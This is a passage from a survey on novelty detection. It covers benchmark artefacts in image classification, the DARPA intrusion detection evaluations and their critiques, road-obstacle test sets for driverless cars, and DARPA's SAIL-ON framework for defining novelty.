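The error is harder to notice with some other detectors. On the same faulty test, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555 and KNN scored 0.634, which a researcher could easily mistake for ordinary results on a hard problem. After the correction, they scored 0.937 and 0.924.

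#### A test for the error

Balachandran therefore proposed a test that compares ordinary detectors with a linear oracle, much like the one Li and colleagues trained, instead of relying on a score below 0.5. A network trained on memos has learned features that distinguish them from other documents, so the oracle should separate them almost perfectly. An ordinary detector should do badly because memos are part of its familiar data. The test raises an alarm when the oracle's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the better of Mahalanobis and KNN is below 0.65.

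To check the test, Balachandran deliberately made the error in 20 image experiments and avoided it in 32 others. The test caught 18 of the 20 and raised one false alarm. It missed the class "cat" in CIFAR-10 with both types of network. The most convincing evidence comes from matched pairs with the same network and class. The better detector scored between 0.25 and 0.78 when the class was in its familiar data, and between 0.81 and 1.00 when it wasn't. However, all 52 experiments used the same four networks, so they are far from independent.

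The test is less reliable on the error that prompted it. It flagged the memos in only two of five runs when it used the features that Balachandran recommends for such checks, and it caught them decisively only when it used the original detector's measurements.

#### The audit of 24 benchmark pairs

Balachandran then applied the test to 24 standard pairs of familiar and novel image datasets, of the kind that OpenOOD uses. It flagged one, in which the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 was the novelty. This was a false positive. No trained class had got into the novel set, but CIFAR-100's detailed categories overlap considerably with CIFAR-10's broad ones, which makes the pair hard for any detector. The audit found no case of the original error, since it is difficult to train on a class by accident when the novelties come from a separate dataset.

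In two of the 24 pairs, the test did not detect the kind of error that Bitterwolf and colleagues found. The familiar data in these pairs are CIFAR-10, and the novelties come from STL-10, which shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Balachandran counts the STL-10 images as near novelties, but a photograph of a familiar class isn't novel just because it comes from another collection.

If each class supplies a tenth of STL-10's images, a detector that flagged the one new class perfectly but did no better than chance on the other nine would have an AUROC of about 0.55. The better detector reached 0.803 with one network and 0.767 with the other, and the oracle scored 1.000. These higher scores came mostly from distinguishing one collection of photographs from another.

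## Simulating attacks on computer networks

Intrusion detection systems watch a network or a single computer for signs of attack. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two approaches. Misuse detection compares traffic with the signatures of known attacks. Anomaly detection learns what harmless traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, which makes it a form of novelty detection.

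Unlike new diseases and vehicles, new attacks are often designed to get past the detectors already in use. An attacker who knows which attacks a detector catches can choose a different attack, so even a representative sample of today's attacks may not stay representative.

Familiar data are also hard to collect for networks, although they were easy to collect for images. Network traffic contains private emails and passwords, so organisations rarely share it, and public archives remove message contents. Real traffic also comes without labels. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, recorded traffic at a university server behind a firewall and still found 33 suspicious web requests by hand. They acknowledge that finding every attack would be difficult, so a detector trained on such a recording may learn to treat some attacks as normal.

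### A simulated air force base

In 1998, MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a shared test of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain why they simulated the traffic. Attacking a working network and recording the result would have exposed private information and might have damaged the network. Cleaning a recording would have meant examining every email, file transfer and browser session, and inserting attacks into it afterwards could have left artefacts.

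The test bed imitated the traffic between a small Air Force base and the internet. Programs simulated hundreds of users, including programmers who edited and compiled code and secretaries who edited documents. A few real machines simulated thousands. Some emails were random text that matched the word-pair frequencies of about 10,000 real messages, and the web pages were copied from thousands of real sites.

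The attacks fell into four categories:

- probes, which scan a network for weaknesses
- denial of service, which disrupts a machine or service
- remote-to-local attacks, which give an outsider access to a machine
- user-to-root attacks, which give an ordinary user full control of one

Preparing each attack took between a week and a month. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with labelled attacks, and then two weeks of unlabelled traffic containing 120 attacks.

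The test included 15 kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. Eleven were new or recent. The evaluators invented the other four by looking for weaknesses that nobody had exploited, much as DARPA's later SAIL-ON programme invented novelties in secret.

At ten false alarms a day, the two best systems in each category detected between 63% and 93% of old attacks on average. Their average detection rate for new denial-of-service and remote-to-local attacks was below 25%. The three best systems that covered all four categories completely missed nine of the 15 new kinds of attack, including all four invented ones. Not all the missed attacks were subtle. One sent about 10,000 identical emails to a single user within a few seconds.

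Systems detected new probes and user-to-root attacks about as well as old ones, and Lippmann and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the new attacks and the old. Most of the systems had rules for recognising attacks, so a new attack that resembled an old one could trigger the same rule. The pattern is reversed in image benchmarks, where novelties close to the known classes are the hardest to detect.

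One system learned normal sequences of system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. It detected all 22 user-to-root attacks on the one machine that recorded these calls, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. Two systems with handwritten rules detected 77% and 91% of the same attacks, with less than one false alarm a day.

### Old and new attacks in 1999

The second evaluation focused on new attacks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports results for 18 systems from eight groups. The test contained about 200 attacks of 58 types. The first and third of the three weeks of training traffic contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn from clean data. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the second week contained some attacks from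 1998 and several new ones, mainly to show participants how to report what they detected.

The best systems in each category detected 72% of the old attacks and 19% of the new ones, with no more than ten false alarms a day. These figures overstate the systems' performance, because the evaluators scored each system only on the attacks its developers had designed it to detect.

The evaluators also simulated an opponent who adapts. In 1998, they had disguised some attacks but included examples of disguised attacks in the training data, and systems detected the disguised attacks about as well as the others. For 1999, they rewrote old attacks specifically to get past the previous year's network-based detectors. Systems that relied on network traffic did much worse on the rewritten attacks than on the originals, but systems that used a single machine's activity records still detected them well.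 The detectors had changed between the two years, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a measured detection rate may not hold against an opponent who has studied the detectors.

Every system missed every example of ten attack types. Four of those types were new, four were rewritten versions of old attacks, and two were simply old.

A later analysis of the attacks on Windows NT found that signatures written for each attack could have caught all but two of them, with far fewer than ten false alarms a day. The data already contained the evidence, but writing the signatures required knowing the attacks. Mahoney and Chan make the same point about predicting future attacks, writing that "if we can, we do not need intrusion detection". The National Academies committee described the same paradox more than 20 years later.

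### Whether the simulated traffic was realistic

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that the evaluators had not shown that their background traffic would cause false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real internet traffic is full of harmless oddities, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from badly written software. As far as McHugh could tell from the published record, the evaluators had not considered these when generating the background traffic.

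McHugh also found the volume of traffic surprisingly low. On four days of training data from 1998, it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits a second, compared with around 500 in a university building with about 100 workstations. With the same mix of traffic, false alarms should rise in proportion to volume, so ten a day in the simulation could become 100 or more in that building. Lippmann and colleagues consider a system with hundreds of false alarms a day almost unusable.

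The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. The 1998 data had 114 user-to-root attacks and 64 probes, although people reported probes far more often than any other kind of attack. A detection rate averaged over that mix is weak evidence of performance on a real network.

In their report on the 1999 evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say the traffic volume matched what they had measured at a small base, but warn that low, steady traffic may explain the low false alarm rates. They planned to check those rates on live traffic. McHugh accepts that an artificial environment might not have affected the results, but thinks the evaluators needed to show that it hadn't.

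### A detector that reads one byte

Mahoney and Chan showed that the simulation affected the results, at least for anomaly detectors that use network traffic. They built a deliberately crude detector that checks one byte of the first packet in each incoming connection. It records which of the byte's 256 possible values occur in training and raises an alarm when any other value appears, at most once a minute.

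The best version used the third byte of the sender's internet address and detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms over the two test weeks. The top four systems in the official evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. When Mahoney and Chan mixed the simulated traffic with real traffic from their university's server, the same detector raised no alarms.

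Flagging unfamiliar addresses had worked in the simulation because it contained so few outside computers. Only 29 addresses connected to the base in the attack-free weeks, and half of them appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic. The university's traffic contained 24,924 addresses, 45% of which connected only once. A real public website gets new visitors constantly, so an unfamiliar address is less suspicious there.

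Another artefact came from the simulation's hardware. Each packet carries a counter that drops by one whenever a router forwards the packet. In many attacks, this counter was one lower than in the background traffic, probably because the evaluators generated the attacks on a different physical machine. A detector could appear to detect attacks by learning to recognise that machine. The detectors that scored well on STL-10 had a similar advantage.

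Mahoney and Chan then tested more serious detectors, including four of their own. They judged a detection plausible if the feature that triggered it had something to do with the attack. The table gives the number of attacks detected, out of 177, with 100 false alarms over the test period:

| Detector | Simulated traffic | Plausible | Mixed traffic | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
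| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Mixing in real traffic removed most of the implausible detections, as Mahoney and Chan had hoped, but it also removed between 38% and 56% of the plausible ones, so the simulation had inflated both. The exact numbers are uncertain because their criteria for plausibility were, they admit, somewhat subjective. In addition, all the real traffic came from one server, and undiscovered attacks in it may have hidden some of the simulated ones.

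One recommendation is to keep the simulated attacks and add real background traffic. This makes the test more realistic, but privacy concerns usually prevent researchers from sharing the real traffic, so others can only partly reproduce the results.

Rimmer and colleagues describe a newer compromise, in which researchers publish summaries of real connections. Each summary lists the two computers, the times and the amount of data, but leaves out the contents. This protects privacy and works even when the contents are encrypted. However, the summaries would not reveal an attack that is visible only in the contents, and somebody still has to label the connections.

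### KDD Cup 99 and the closed-world critique

By 2000, more than 90 sites had downloaded at least part of Lincoln Laboratory's 1998 data. The organisers of KDD Cup 99, a machine-learning contest, gave a processed subset to about two dozen participants, who did well on what Lippmann and colleagues call "a constrained intrusion detection task". Researchers kept using the contest data as a benchmark for many years.

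Mahoney and Chan analysed only the 1999 traffic, but they expect the 1998 traffic to have the same artefacts because the evaluators generated it in the same way. The contest data may still contain some of these artefacts, although processing could have removed others.

They also defend testing anomaly detectors on old attacks. Such a detector learns only from normal traffic, so any attack is new to it, even one from 1998. This makes old attacks a fair test of whether a detector can find something it wasn't trained on. But using the result to predict performance on future attacks still requires assuming that the old attacks are representative of future ones, which is especially doubtful when attackers can study the same public dataset.

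In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued more generally that machine learning is better at finding things that resemble past examples than at finding novelty. A spam filter, for instance, can learn from many examples of both spam and ordinary email, and most new spam resembles old spam. An anomaly detector has examples of normal traffic only, so treating everything else as an attack is justified only if those examples cover all harmless traffic.

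The university's traffic shows how badly that assumption can fail. More than half of the outside addresses appeared only in the second half of the recording. The recording also contained 807 different names for visitors' software, 44% of which appeared only once. Most of this novelty was presumably harmless, so a novelty detector could correctly flag every new address and still be useless for finding attacks.

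Rimmer and colleagues are more hopeful. They consider anomaly detection particularly promising because attacks keep changing and it needs no signatures. This explains the interest in anomaly detection but isn't evidence that it works, and they concede that after 40 years of effort, intrusion detection systems still regularly raise false alarms.

The 1998 system-call detector is better evidence for their view. Mahoney and Chan think the kind of data it used may be free of the artefacts, because real hardware and software produced it. But scripts simulated most of the users, so real people might have caused more false alarms. The narrow task may also have helped, since a single system program probably behaves much more predictably than all the visitors to a website.

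### Twenty attacks in a million events

Attacks are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Stefan Axelsson's work on intrusion detection made this argument well known. Suppose that a network records a million events a day, 20 of which are attacks, and that a detector catches all 20 but also flags 1% of harmless events. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{20}{20 + 0.01 \times 999{,}980} \approx 0.002$$

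About 10,000 of the day's alarms are false, and only 0.2% are real, even if the detector catches every attack. Yet such a detector would have an AUROC of at least 0.99, better than almost any score in the image benchmarks. For half of its alarms to be real, it could flag only about one harmless event in 50,000.

The Lincoln Laboratory evaluations used a much stricter false-alarm threshold than 1%. In 1998, ten false alarms a day meant about one for every 6,600 normal sessions. At that rate, a million events would produce about 150 false alarms. If the detector still caught all 20 attacks, about 12% of its alarms would be real.

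False alarms also limit how many examples of new attacks an operator can collect, because an analyst has to find an attack among them before labeling it. An analyst who checks 200 of the 10,020 daily alarms at random will find an attack about once every two and a half days. Most of those attacks will probably be of known kinds. If two of the 20 daily attacks are new, the analyst will find a new one about every 25 days. Checking the highest-scoring alarms first would help only if the detector rates attacks as more unfamiliar than harmless but unusual activity.

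The new attacks found this way are also a biased sample, because analysts never see an attack that raises no alarm. A detector tested on them would seem to miss very little, since it had already caught every one.

Liu and colleagues' method would avoid the labelling, but it would need far more data. Even if all 20 attacks counted as novel, their formula would require nearly nine trillion events in each sample to reach the same accuracy and confidence as in the earlier example. Collecting one sample would take about 24,000 years at a million events a day.

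## Staging, pasting and searching for road obstacles

Pallets rarely fall off lorries, so researchers testing whether a driverless car would notice one usually have to stage the scene or supply an image of it. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) uses real objects placed in front of a moving car. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) uses cut-out objects pasted into street photographs. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) combines strange road scenes found on the web with scenes staged for the dataset. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains rare objects mined from existing driving recordings.

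| Test set | Who chose the objects | Kinds | Images | What the choice tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Researchers, who placed them on roads | 37 | 2,104 | Anything too big or dangerous to put on a road |
| Fishyscapes Static | Researchers, from a list of common objects | 12 | 1,030 | Anything not on the list |
| RoadAnomaly21 (SegmentMeIfYouCan) | Researchers searching the web | 26 | 100 | Anything nobody photographed or searched for |
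| RoadObstacle21 (SegmentMeIfYouCan) | Researchers, who placed them on roads | 31 | 327 | Anything too big or dangerous to put on a road |
| CODA | Software filters, then annotators | 34 | 1,500 | Anything the filters took for something ordinary |

These numbers of kinds are small. If the kinds were a random sample, a detector that missed none of them could still miss up to 8% of kinds for Lost and Found and 22% for Fishyscapes Static. Published counts also differ. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) lists 42 kinds for Lost and Found, while Chan and colleagues count nine in its test half. With nine kinds, the bound for Lost and Found rises to 28%.

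A dataset with more images doesn't necessarily contain more kinds of novelty. Vistas-NP, the largest of the 16 datasets in Bogdoll and colleagues' survey, has 11,167 images but only four kinds of novelty, all of them people. Its designers made it by removing every human class from the training data.

### Objects placed on the road

Pinggera and colleagues, most of whom worked at the carmaker Daimler, set out objects such as a pallet, a football, a tyre and a toy car at 13 locations. They filmed 112 sequences with a pair of cameras and labelled every tenth frame. They say they chose the objects to reproduce "a representative set" of what might appear on a road. This relies on the representativeness assumption again, and the paper doesn't compare the selection with records of real debris.

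The test half of Lost and Found contains 35 of the dataset's 37 kinds of obstacle, but 26 of those also appear in the training half. Only the other nine can be used to test whether a trained detector copes with a new kind of obstacle.

This mattered little for Pinggera and colleagues' detector, which uses the two camera views to classify each patch of the image as flat like a road or standing up from it. A new object is no harder for it to detect than a familiar one, as long as the object is tall enough. In one of their example scenes, every detector they tested, including their own, missed a low piece of squared timber on the road. They also left some objects under 5 cm high out of the results as not hazardous. This might exclude a plank with nails in it.

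Staged objects have real shadows and real camera noise, so a detector can't find them by spotting a bad edit. But researchers can stage only what they can carry to a street and safely leave in front of a car. Lost and Found, for example, covers small hazards but not overturned lorries.

The locations are also limited in variety. Blum and colleagues describe them as small residential streets, industrial areas and big car parks. A detector that flagged anything standing on bare tarmac could do well there without recognising novelty.

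### Objects pasted into photographs

Most of these tests use Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from European cities, as the familiar data. Networks trained on it perform segmentation, assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. A novelty detector for segmentation also scores every pixel for novelty.

For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues pasted 12 kinds of object that Cityscapes lacks, including cows, sofas and aeroplanes, into Cityscapes images. They cut the objects out of PASCAL VOC, the set of outlined photographs that Dietterich and Guyer used. Sizes and positions were random, but mammals were more likely to appear in the lower half of the image and aeroplanes in the upper half.

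Pasting an object, such as a cow, into an image takes little work and gives exact labels for every pixel. But a detector may pick up traces of the pasting rather than the object itself. Blum and colleagues processed the cut-outs to match their surroundings but skipped the steps that need a 3D model of the object, such as adjusting its shadows and lighting.

They also worried that developers would fit their detectors to the test. If the familiar images and the novel objects are both public, nobody can tell a general novelty detector from a classifier that has learned those particular objects. So they published 30 images and kept the other 1,000 hidden. For a second set, Fishyscapes Web, they planned to download new objects every three months and run the submitted programs on them, so some test images would not exist when a developer submitted a program. The objects would still come from a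 human-written list of keywords.

To check whether detectors were responding to the pasting, they relabelled 375 images from Lost and Found and included those as a third set. The table gives average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, for six of the scores they tested:

| Score | Staged objects | Pasted from PASCAL VOC | Pasted from web, March 2019 | Pasted from web, June 2019 |
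|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned density of features | 0.043 | 0.621 | 0.789 | 0.419 |
| Nearest neighbours in feature space | 0.035 | 0.440 | 0.504 | 0.365 |
| Extra "none of these" class | 0.103 | 0.450 | 0.529 | 0.568 |
| Bayesian network | 0.098 | 0.487 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| Dirichlet network | 0.343 | 0.313 | 0.277 | 0.436 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.018 | 0.129 | 0.177 | 0.178 |

(The first score estimates how common an image's features are in the training data. The Bayesian and Dirichlet networks are two ways of training a network to represent its own uncertainty.)

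The staged objects cover far fewer pixels, so even random scores would have a lower average precision on them. Comparing the scores within each column therefore makes more sense. By average precision, learned density was the best of 11 scores on the PASCAL VOC objects but fifth on the staged ones. The Dirichlet network was seventh on the PASCAL VOC objects and best on the staged ones. However, at a threshold that caught 95% of novel pixels, the Dirichlet network had the highest false alarm rate that Blum and colleagues report for the staged objects.

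Between March and June, the pasting improved with the addition of motion blur, blur for distance, and glow. The average precision of learned density dropped from 0.789 to 0.419, and that of nearest neighbours from 0.504 to 0.365. The other scores in the table rose or barely changed. The pasted objects were also new, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but if the June objects had simply been harder, the other scores should have fallen too. Learned density and nearest neighbours, the two feature-based scores, had probably been detecting the pasting to some extent.

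### Scenes from the web

RoadAnomaly21 avoids pasting by using 100 photographs of real things on or near real roads, such as elephants, horses, tents, a piano and a boat trailer. Chan and colleagues counted an object as novel if it fitted none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. At least three people reviewed each image's labels.

A web search, however, finds only objects that the searcher thought to look for and that someone thought worth photographing. People who photograph an elephant on a road also tend to make it the subject of the picture. The novel objects in RoadAnomaly21 take up 4.1% of the image on average, compared with 0.1% in RoadObstacle21, where Chan and colleagues placed the objects themselves. A car needs to detect most hazards while they are far away and look small.

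The backgrounds are unusual too, because the photographs come from around the world. In tests that score whole images, such differences between collections usually make novelties easier to detect. In segmentation, they can make novelties harder to detect, because the familiar and novel pixels come from the same photograph. If a road looks nothing like the roads in Cityscapes, the detector may flag it as novel. Blum and colleagues saw many such false alarms in the Lost and Found scenes.

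Some objects don't clearly belong inside or outside the known classes. A rickshaw, for example, might or might not count as a car. In RoadObstacle21, Chan and colleagues avoid this question by counting anything on the road as an obstacle, whether or not its class is familiar. All of their obstacles, which include stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, would count as novel anyway.

The best detector in Chan and colleagues' 2021 results was maximised entropy, a form of outlier exposure applied to pixels. It reached a pixel-level average precision of 0.855 on RoadAnomaly21, but a few large objects supply most of the novel pixels. When they counted separate regions and required the flagged area to overlap a region by more than half, the same detector missed 115 of the 262 novel regions and raised 421 false alarms.

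They warn against taking the benchmark as a guarantee of safety, and say its scale is "not even close to sufficient" to represent every type of anomaly.

### The same detectors on four test sets

Chan and colleagues also ran their detectors on Lost and Found and on 100 of the images that Blum and colleagues had relabelled. They first removed pictures from Lost and Found in which children or bicycles counted as novel, since Cityscapes contains both. These are the average precisions for seven of the detectors:

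| Detector | RoadAnomaly21 (web) | RoadObstacle21 (staged) | Lost and Found (staged) | Lost and Found, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.779 | 0.443 |
| SynBoost | 0.564 | 0.703 | 0.818 | 0.649 |
| Image resynthesis | 0.523 | 0.372 | 0.571 | 0.051 |
| Learned density | 0.375 | 0.008 | 0.617 | 0.089 |
| Extra "none of these" class | 0.368 | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.117 |
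| Maximum softmax | 0.280 | 0.157 | 0.301 | 0.056 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.200 | 0.209 | 0.550 | 0.329 |

Learned density did worst of 11 detectors on RoadObstacle21 but came fourth on Lost and Found. Chan and colleagues point to the road surfaces, which vary much more in RoadObstacle21. A detector that has learned what Cityscapes roads look like can treat a dirty or snowy road as new. The difference between staging and searching can't explain the result, because both sets consist of real objects that researchers placed on real roads.

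The last two columns come from the same collection of recordings, but the scores differ greatly. The Lost and Found scores cover only the road and the obstacles on it, while the scores for the relabelled images also cover the rest of the street. Image resynthesis, which redraws the scene from the network's output and flags whatever doesn't match the original, had an average precision of 0.571 on Lost and Found and 0.051 on the relabelled images. It presumably raised many false alarms away from the road. Whether those matter depends on how the car would respond to them.

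The rankings are more consistent near the top, though. Maximised entropy and SynBoost, both trained on examples of novelty, were among the top three on all four sets. The order changes most among the weaker detectors, so a developer who chose one of those based on a single test set could easily choose badly.

The choice of measure can also change how methods rank. According to *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024), its method ranked first on the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark by three measures, fourth by average precision and sixth by how closely the flagged areas matched the novel objects.

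### Objects mined from recordings

In the other test sets, researchers decided what would be in front of the car. CODA's objects were already there when somebody recorded the drive. Most of its scenes come from ONCE, a collection of about a million scenes from Chinese cities. Li, Chen and colleagues, many of them at Huawei, searched it in four steps:

1. Take the readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. Remove the ground and group the remaining points into objects.
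2. Discard any object that a segmentation network labels as background, such as a building or plants.
3. Discard any object that overlaps with something an ordinary object detector recognises, such as a car or pedestrian.
4. Have people inspect what is left.

The software eliminated about 90% of the scenes. From the rest, the annotators kept 1,057, or about one in a thousand of the original scenes. They picked the other 443 scenes in CODA by hand from two smaller datasets whose labels already marked uncommon objects.

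Mining comes closest to sampling what cars encounter on the road, but it mostly finds objects that are rare in datasets rather than unforeseen. Most of the objects in CODA, for example, are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, which count as novel only because the list of common classes has six entries.

The third step also selects objects because a detector failed on them. A cyclist is discarded if the detector recognises it, but may end up in CODA if the detector misses it. Similar detectors will therefore tend to do badly on CODA. The best detector that Li, Chen and colleagues tested had an average recall of 12.8% on the whole of CODA and 10.2% on the filtered part. Average recall is the share of objects found, averaged over looser and stricter requirements for how well the detector's box fits. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that the filtered part is harder. However, the parts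 also come from different countries and contain different objects, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

The filters can also remove the novelties that matter most. The second step discards a fallen tree if the segmentation network labels it as vegetation, and the third discards a Onewheel rider if the detector mistakes the rider for a pedestrian. CODA therefore probably contains too few objects that a network confidently mistakes for something familiar. Annotators added objects that the filters had missed, but only in scenes already selected.

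Li, Chen and colleagues tested the filters on unusual objects that people had picked by hand from KITTI, a German driving dataset. The filters found 45% of the large objects and 24% of the medium-sized ones, or 64% and 40% when the boxes didn't have to fit as closely. They did far better than the detectors they were compared with, but still missed many objects that a person had noticed. CODA is good for finding a detector's weaknesses, but the miss rates measured on it can't serve as estimates for ordinary driving.

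### Unknown objects that detectors overlook

In many driving systems, an object detector first draws boxes around the things it finds, and a novelty detector then scores each box rather than every pixel. If the object detector draws no box around a camel, the novelty detector can't score it.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard benchmark for such systems hides this failure. The benchmark computes AUROC and FPR95 only from the boxes a detector draws, so images without boxes don't affect the score. In one part of the benchmark, an object detector trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the supposedly novel images. The benchmark also included people and dining tables among its novelties, although the detectors had been trained on them.

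Montoya and colleagues removed the familiar objects by hand and sorted the remaining images into three groups: near, far and farther. For a detector trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, near unknowns include foxes, zebras and laptops, which resemble the familiar dogs, horses and televisions, while far unknowns are less similar. The farther group is for detectors trained on BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes. The new benchmark has 7,767 images, all from general photograph collections rather than test sets of road obstacles.

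On average, the systems found and flagged as unknown about 14% of the labelled near unknowns. For far unknowns, the share was about 3% with scores based on the classifier's output and about 9% with scores based on its features. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear difference between near and far unknowns.

In image classification, near novelties are harder to detect than far ones. Here they were easier to find, but the systems also mistook them for familiar objects more often. A detector trained on horses is likely to draw a box around a zebra, and may then label it a horse. It is more likely to treat an unfamiliar shape as background. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, since an object with few familiar features provides little for the detector to respond to.

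The results for farther unknowns need some caution, because the familiar data changed along with the distance. The detectors trained on BDD100K were also worse at finding their own familiar classes. Annotators had not labelled every unknown object in the photographs, so a system could score lower for finding an unlabelled one.

### Generated scenes

Software can already supply more kinds of obstacle than staging does. StreetHazards, a dataset in Bogdoll and colleagues' survey, uses 250 different 3D objects in a driving simulator. Bogdoll and colleagues note that most of the objects are not in places that matter for driving. Someone also had to build each 3D model.

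With an image or video generator, an engineer could create a scene of a burning lorry in a tunnel from a description alone, then ask for the same scene in fog or at night. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises earlier test sets for low diversity and introduces one with more varied weather, driving situations and objects. Montoya and colleagues suggest adding generated objects to their benchmark as future work.

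Generated objects carry the same risk as pasted ones, because a detector may respond to traces of the generator instead of the object. In Fishyscapes, a few months of improvements to the blending moved learned density from first place to fifth. A developer would need some real objects, as Blum and colleagues had, to check whether detectors rank the same on real and generated objects.

It is harder to say whether a generator can produce a kind of object that was absent from its training data and is unknown to the person writing the prompt. If the prompt names the object, that person already knows about it, so in Dietterich's terms it belongs to the known universe, and the generator has only made images of it easier to produce.

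But the person could leave the object unspecified and ask for a thousand vehicles that don't exist. A generator can combine parts it has learned in ways that appear in none of its training pictures. A Onewheel is roughly a skateboard with one large wheel in the middle, so a generator trained before its invention could conceivably have drawn one. Researchers could test whether generators do this often enough to be useful by training one only on pictures from before a certain date and looking through its output for things invented later.

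Even if the generator drew some of those inventions, nobody could tell in advance which pictures to take seriously. The Onewheel would be one strange picture among thousands, some of them rendering mistakes. The generator's training pictures also give little information about how often each new kind of object will appear on future roads. If a detector missed none of 3,000 generated kinds, the upper bound on the share of kinds it misses would be 0.1%, but that bound would apply only to the kinds of object this generator tends to draw.

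## Inventing novelties in secret for DARPA's SAIL-ON programme

A novelty only has to be new to the system and its developers, so one team can invent novelties, keep them secret, and reveal them during the test. For example, someone who asks an image generator for a burning lorry already knows about burning lorries, but the detector's developers may never have thought of one.

DARPA (2019) announced the SAIL-ON research programme in February of that year. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA complained that researchers had been testing their solutions on novelties they had created themselves. It defined novelty as any situation that violates an implicit or explicit assumption about agents, the environment or their interactions. (An agent is anything that acts, such as a chess program or its opponent.) Its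 examples include a chess game whose objective changes and a poker game in which sevens suddenly become wild. DARPA wanted agents that would notice such a change and still play well.

The call split the work between inventors and developers. Each inventing team chose a domain, such as a board game, and wrote software to generate novelties for it. Development teams built the agents, which had to face novelties in several domains. A government team would check the results and try the agents on a military task. DARPA planned 42 months of work. USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020) gives a start date of November 2019 and a planned end in 2023.

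Lincoln Laboratory had invented four attacks for its 1998 test, and Blum and colleagues had kept most of their road scenes hidden. SAIL-ON invented novelties and kept them secret across a whole programme, in domains that had little in common.

### Novelty in the world and novelty in the sensors

With so many domains, the teams needed a definition of novelty that worked for all of them. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) proposed one in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, which DARPA helped fund. It separates the state of the world, *w*, which the agent never accesses directly, from what the agent's sensors deliver, $x = P(w)$. The agent's experience, *E*, is the set of all world states it has encountered so far, whether or not it remembers them.

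A state is a world novelty if it is sufficiently unlike everything in *E*:

$$\min_{w' \in E} D_w(w', w) > \delta_w$$

Here $D_w$ measures how dissimilar two states are, and $\delta_w$ is the threshold beyond which a difference counts. A state is an observation novelty if the same is true of a second measure, which compares only what the sensors deliver:

$$\min_{w' \in E} D_o(w', w) > \delta_o$$

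This is essentially Dietterich's nearest-example score with a threshold, except that it compares a state with everything the agent has experienced, not only its training data. Boult and colleagues also define agent novelty, which occurs when the agent treats an input as new, rightly or wrongly.

The measures and thresholds depend on the task. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, give an example from Monopoly, where a player must own every street of a colour before building on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place are the only two dark blue streets. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build on it at once, which is a large advantage. If both streets turn lime green, play continues as before. A measure that counted changed colours would rate the second change as larger, while a measure based on play would rate it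 as zero.

#### A cart and a pole

Boult and colleagues illustrate their definitions with CartPole, a simple simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The world state includes gravity, the pole's length, the strength of a push and any steady sideways force. The agent sees only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

A hidden force can still be an observation novelty because it affects how those four numbers change. With the default settings, a push of 10 units on a total mass of 1.1 for 0.02 seconds adds about 0.18 to the cart's velocity, ignoring the pole's swing. An extra sideways force of 2 units would make that about 0.22, which would give an agent that predicted 0.18 some evidence that the world had changed. For CartPole, Boult and colleagues measure dissimilarity as the average squared size of such prediction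 errors.

Suppose there is also a second cart and pole that the agent can't see and that never affects the first. Boult and colleagues call any change to this second cart and pole an imperceptible novelty, because it is new in the world but not in the agent's observations. The reverse is a faux novelty, a new observation of a world that isn't new. Their example is a transmission glitch in the picture of a scene the agent has viewed before.

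A COVID-19 patient with a normal chest X-ray was an imperceptible novelty in early 2020, and a healthy patient X-rayed on a new scanner may be a faux novelty. No detector can catch an imperceptible novelty from a single input, so a test that counts it as a miss is measuring the sensors rather than the detector. Evaluators can separate these cases in a simulator because they know the full state of the world, which nobody knows in a hospital or on a road.

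A novelty can also be visible but harmless. Boult and colleagues measure harm by regret, the loss from an agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. In CartPole, an agent built for the original settings kept the pole up just as well after reasonable changes to gravity or the strength of a push, but a sideways force made it do worse. An agent that ignores a change in gravity may therefore fail a detection test even though its performance hasn't suffered.

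### Eight levels of novelty

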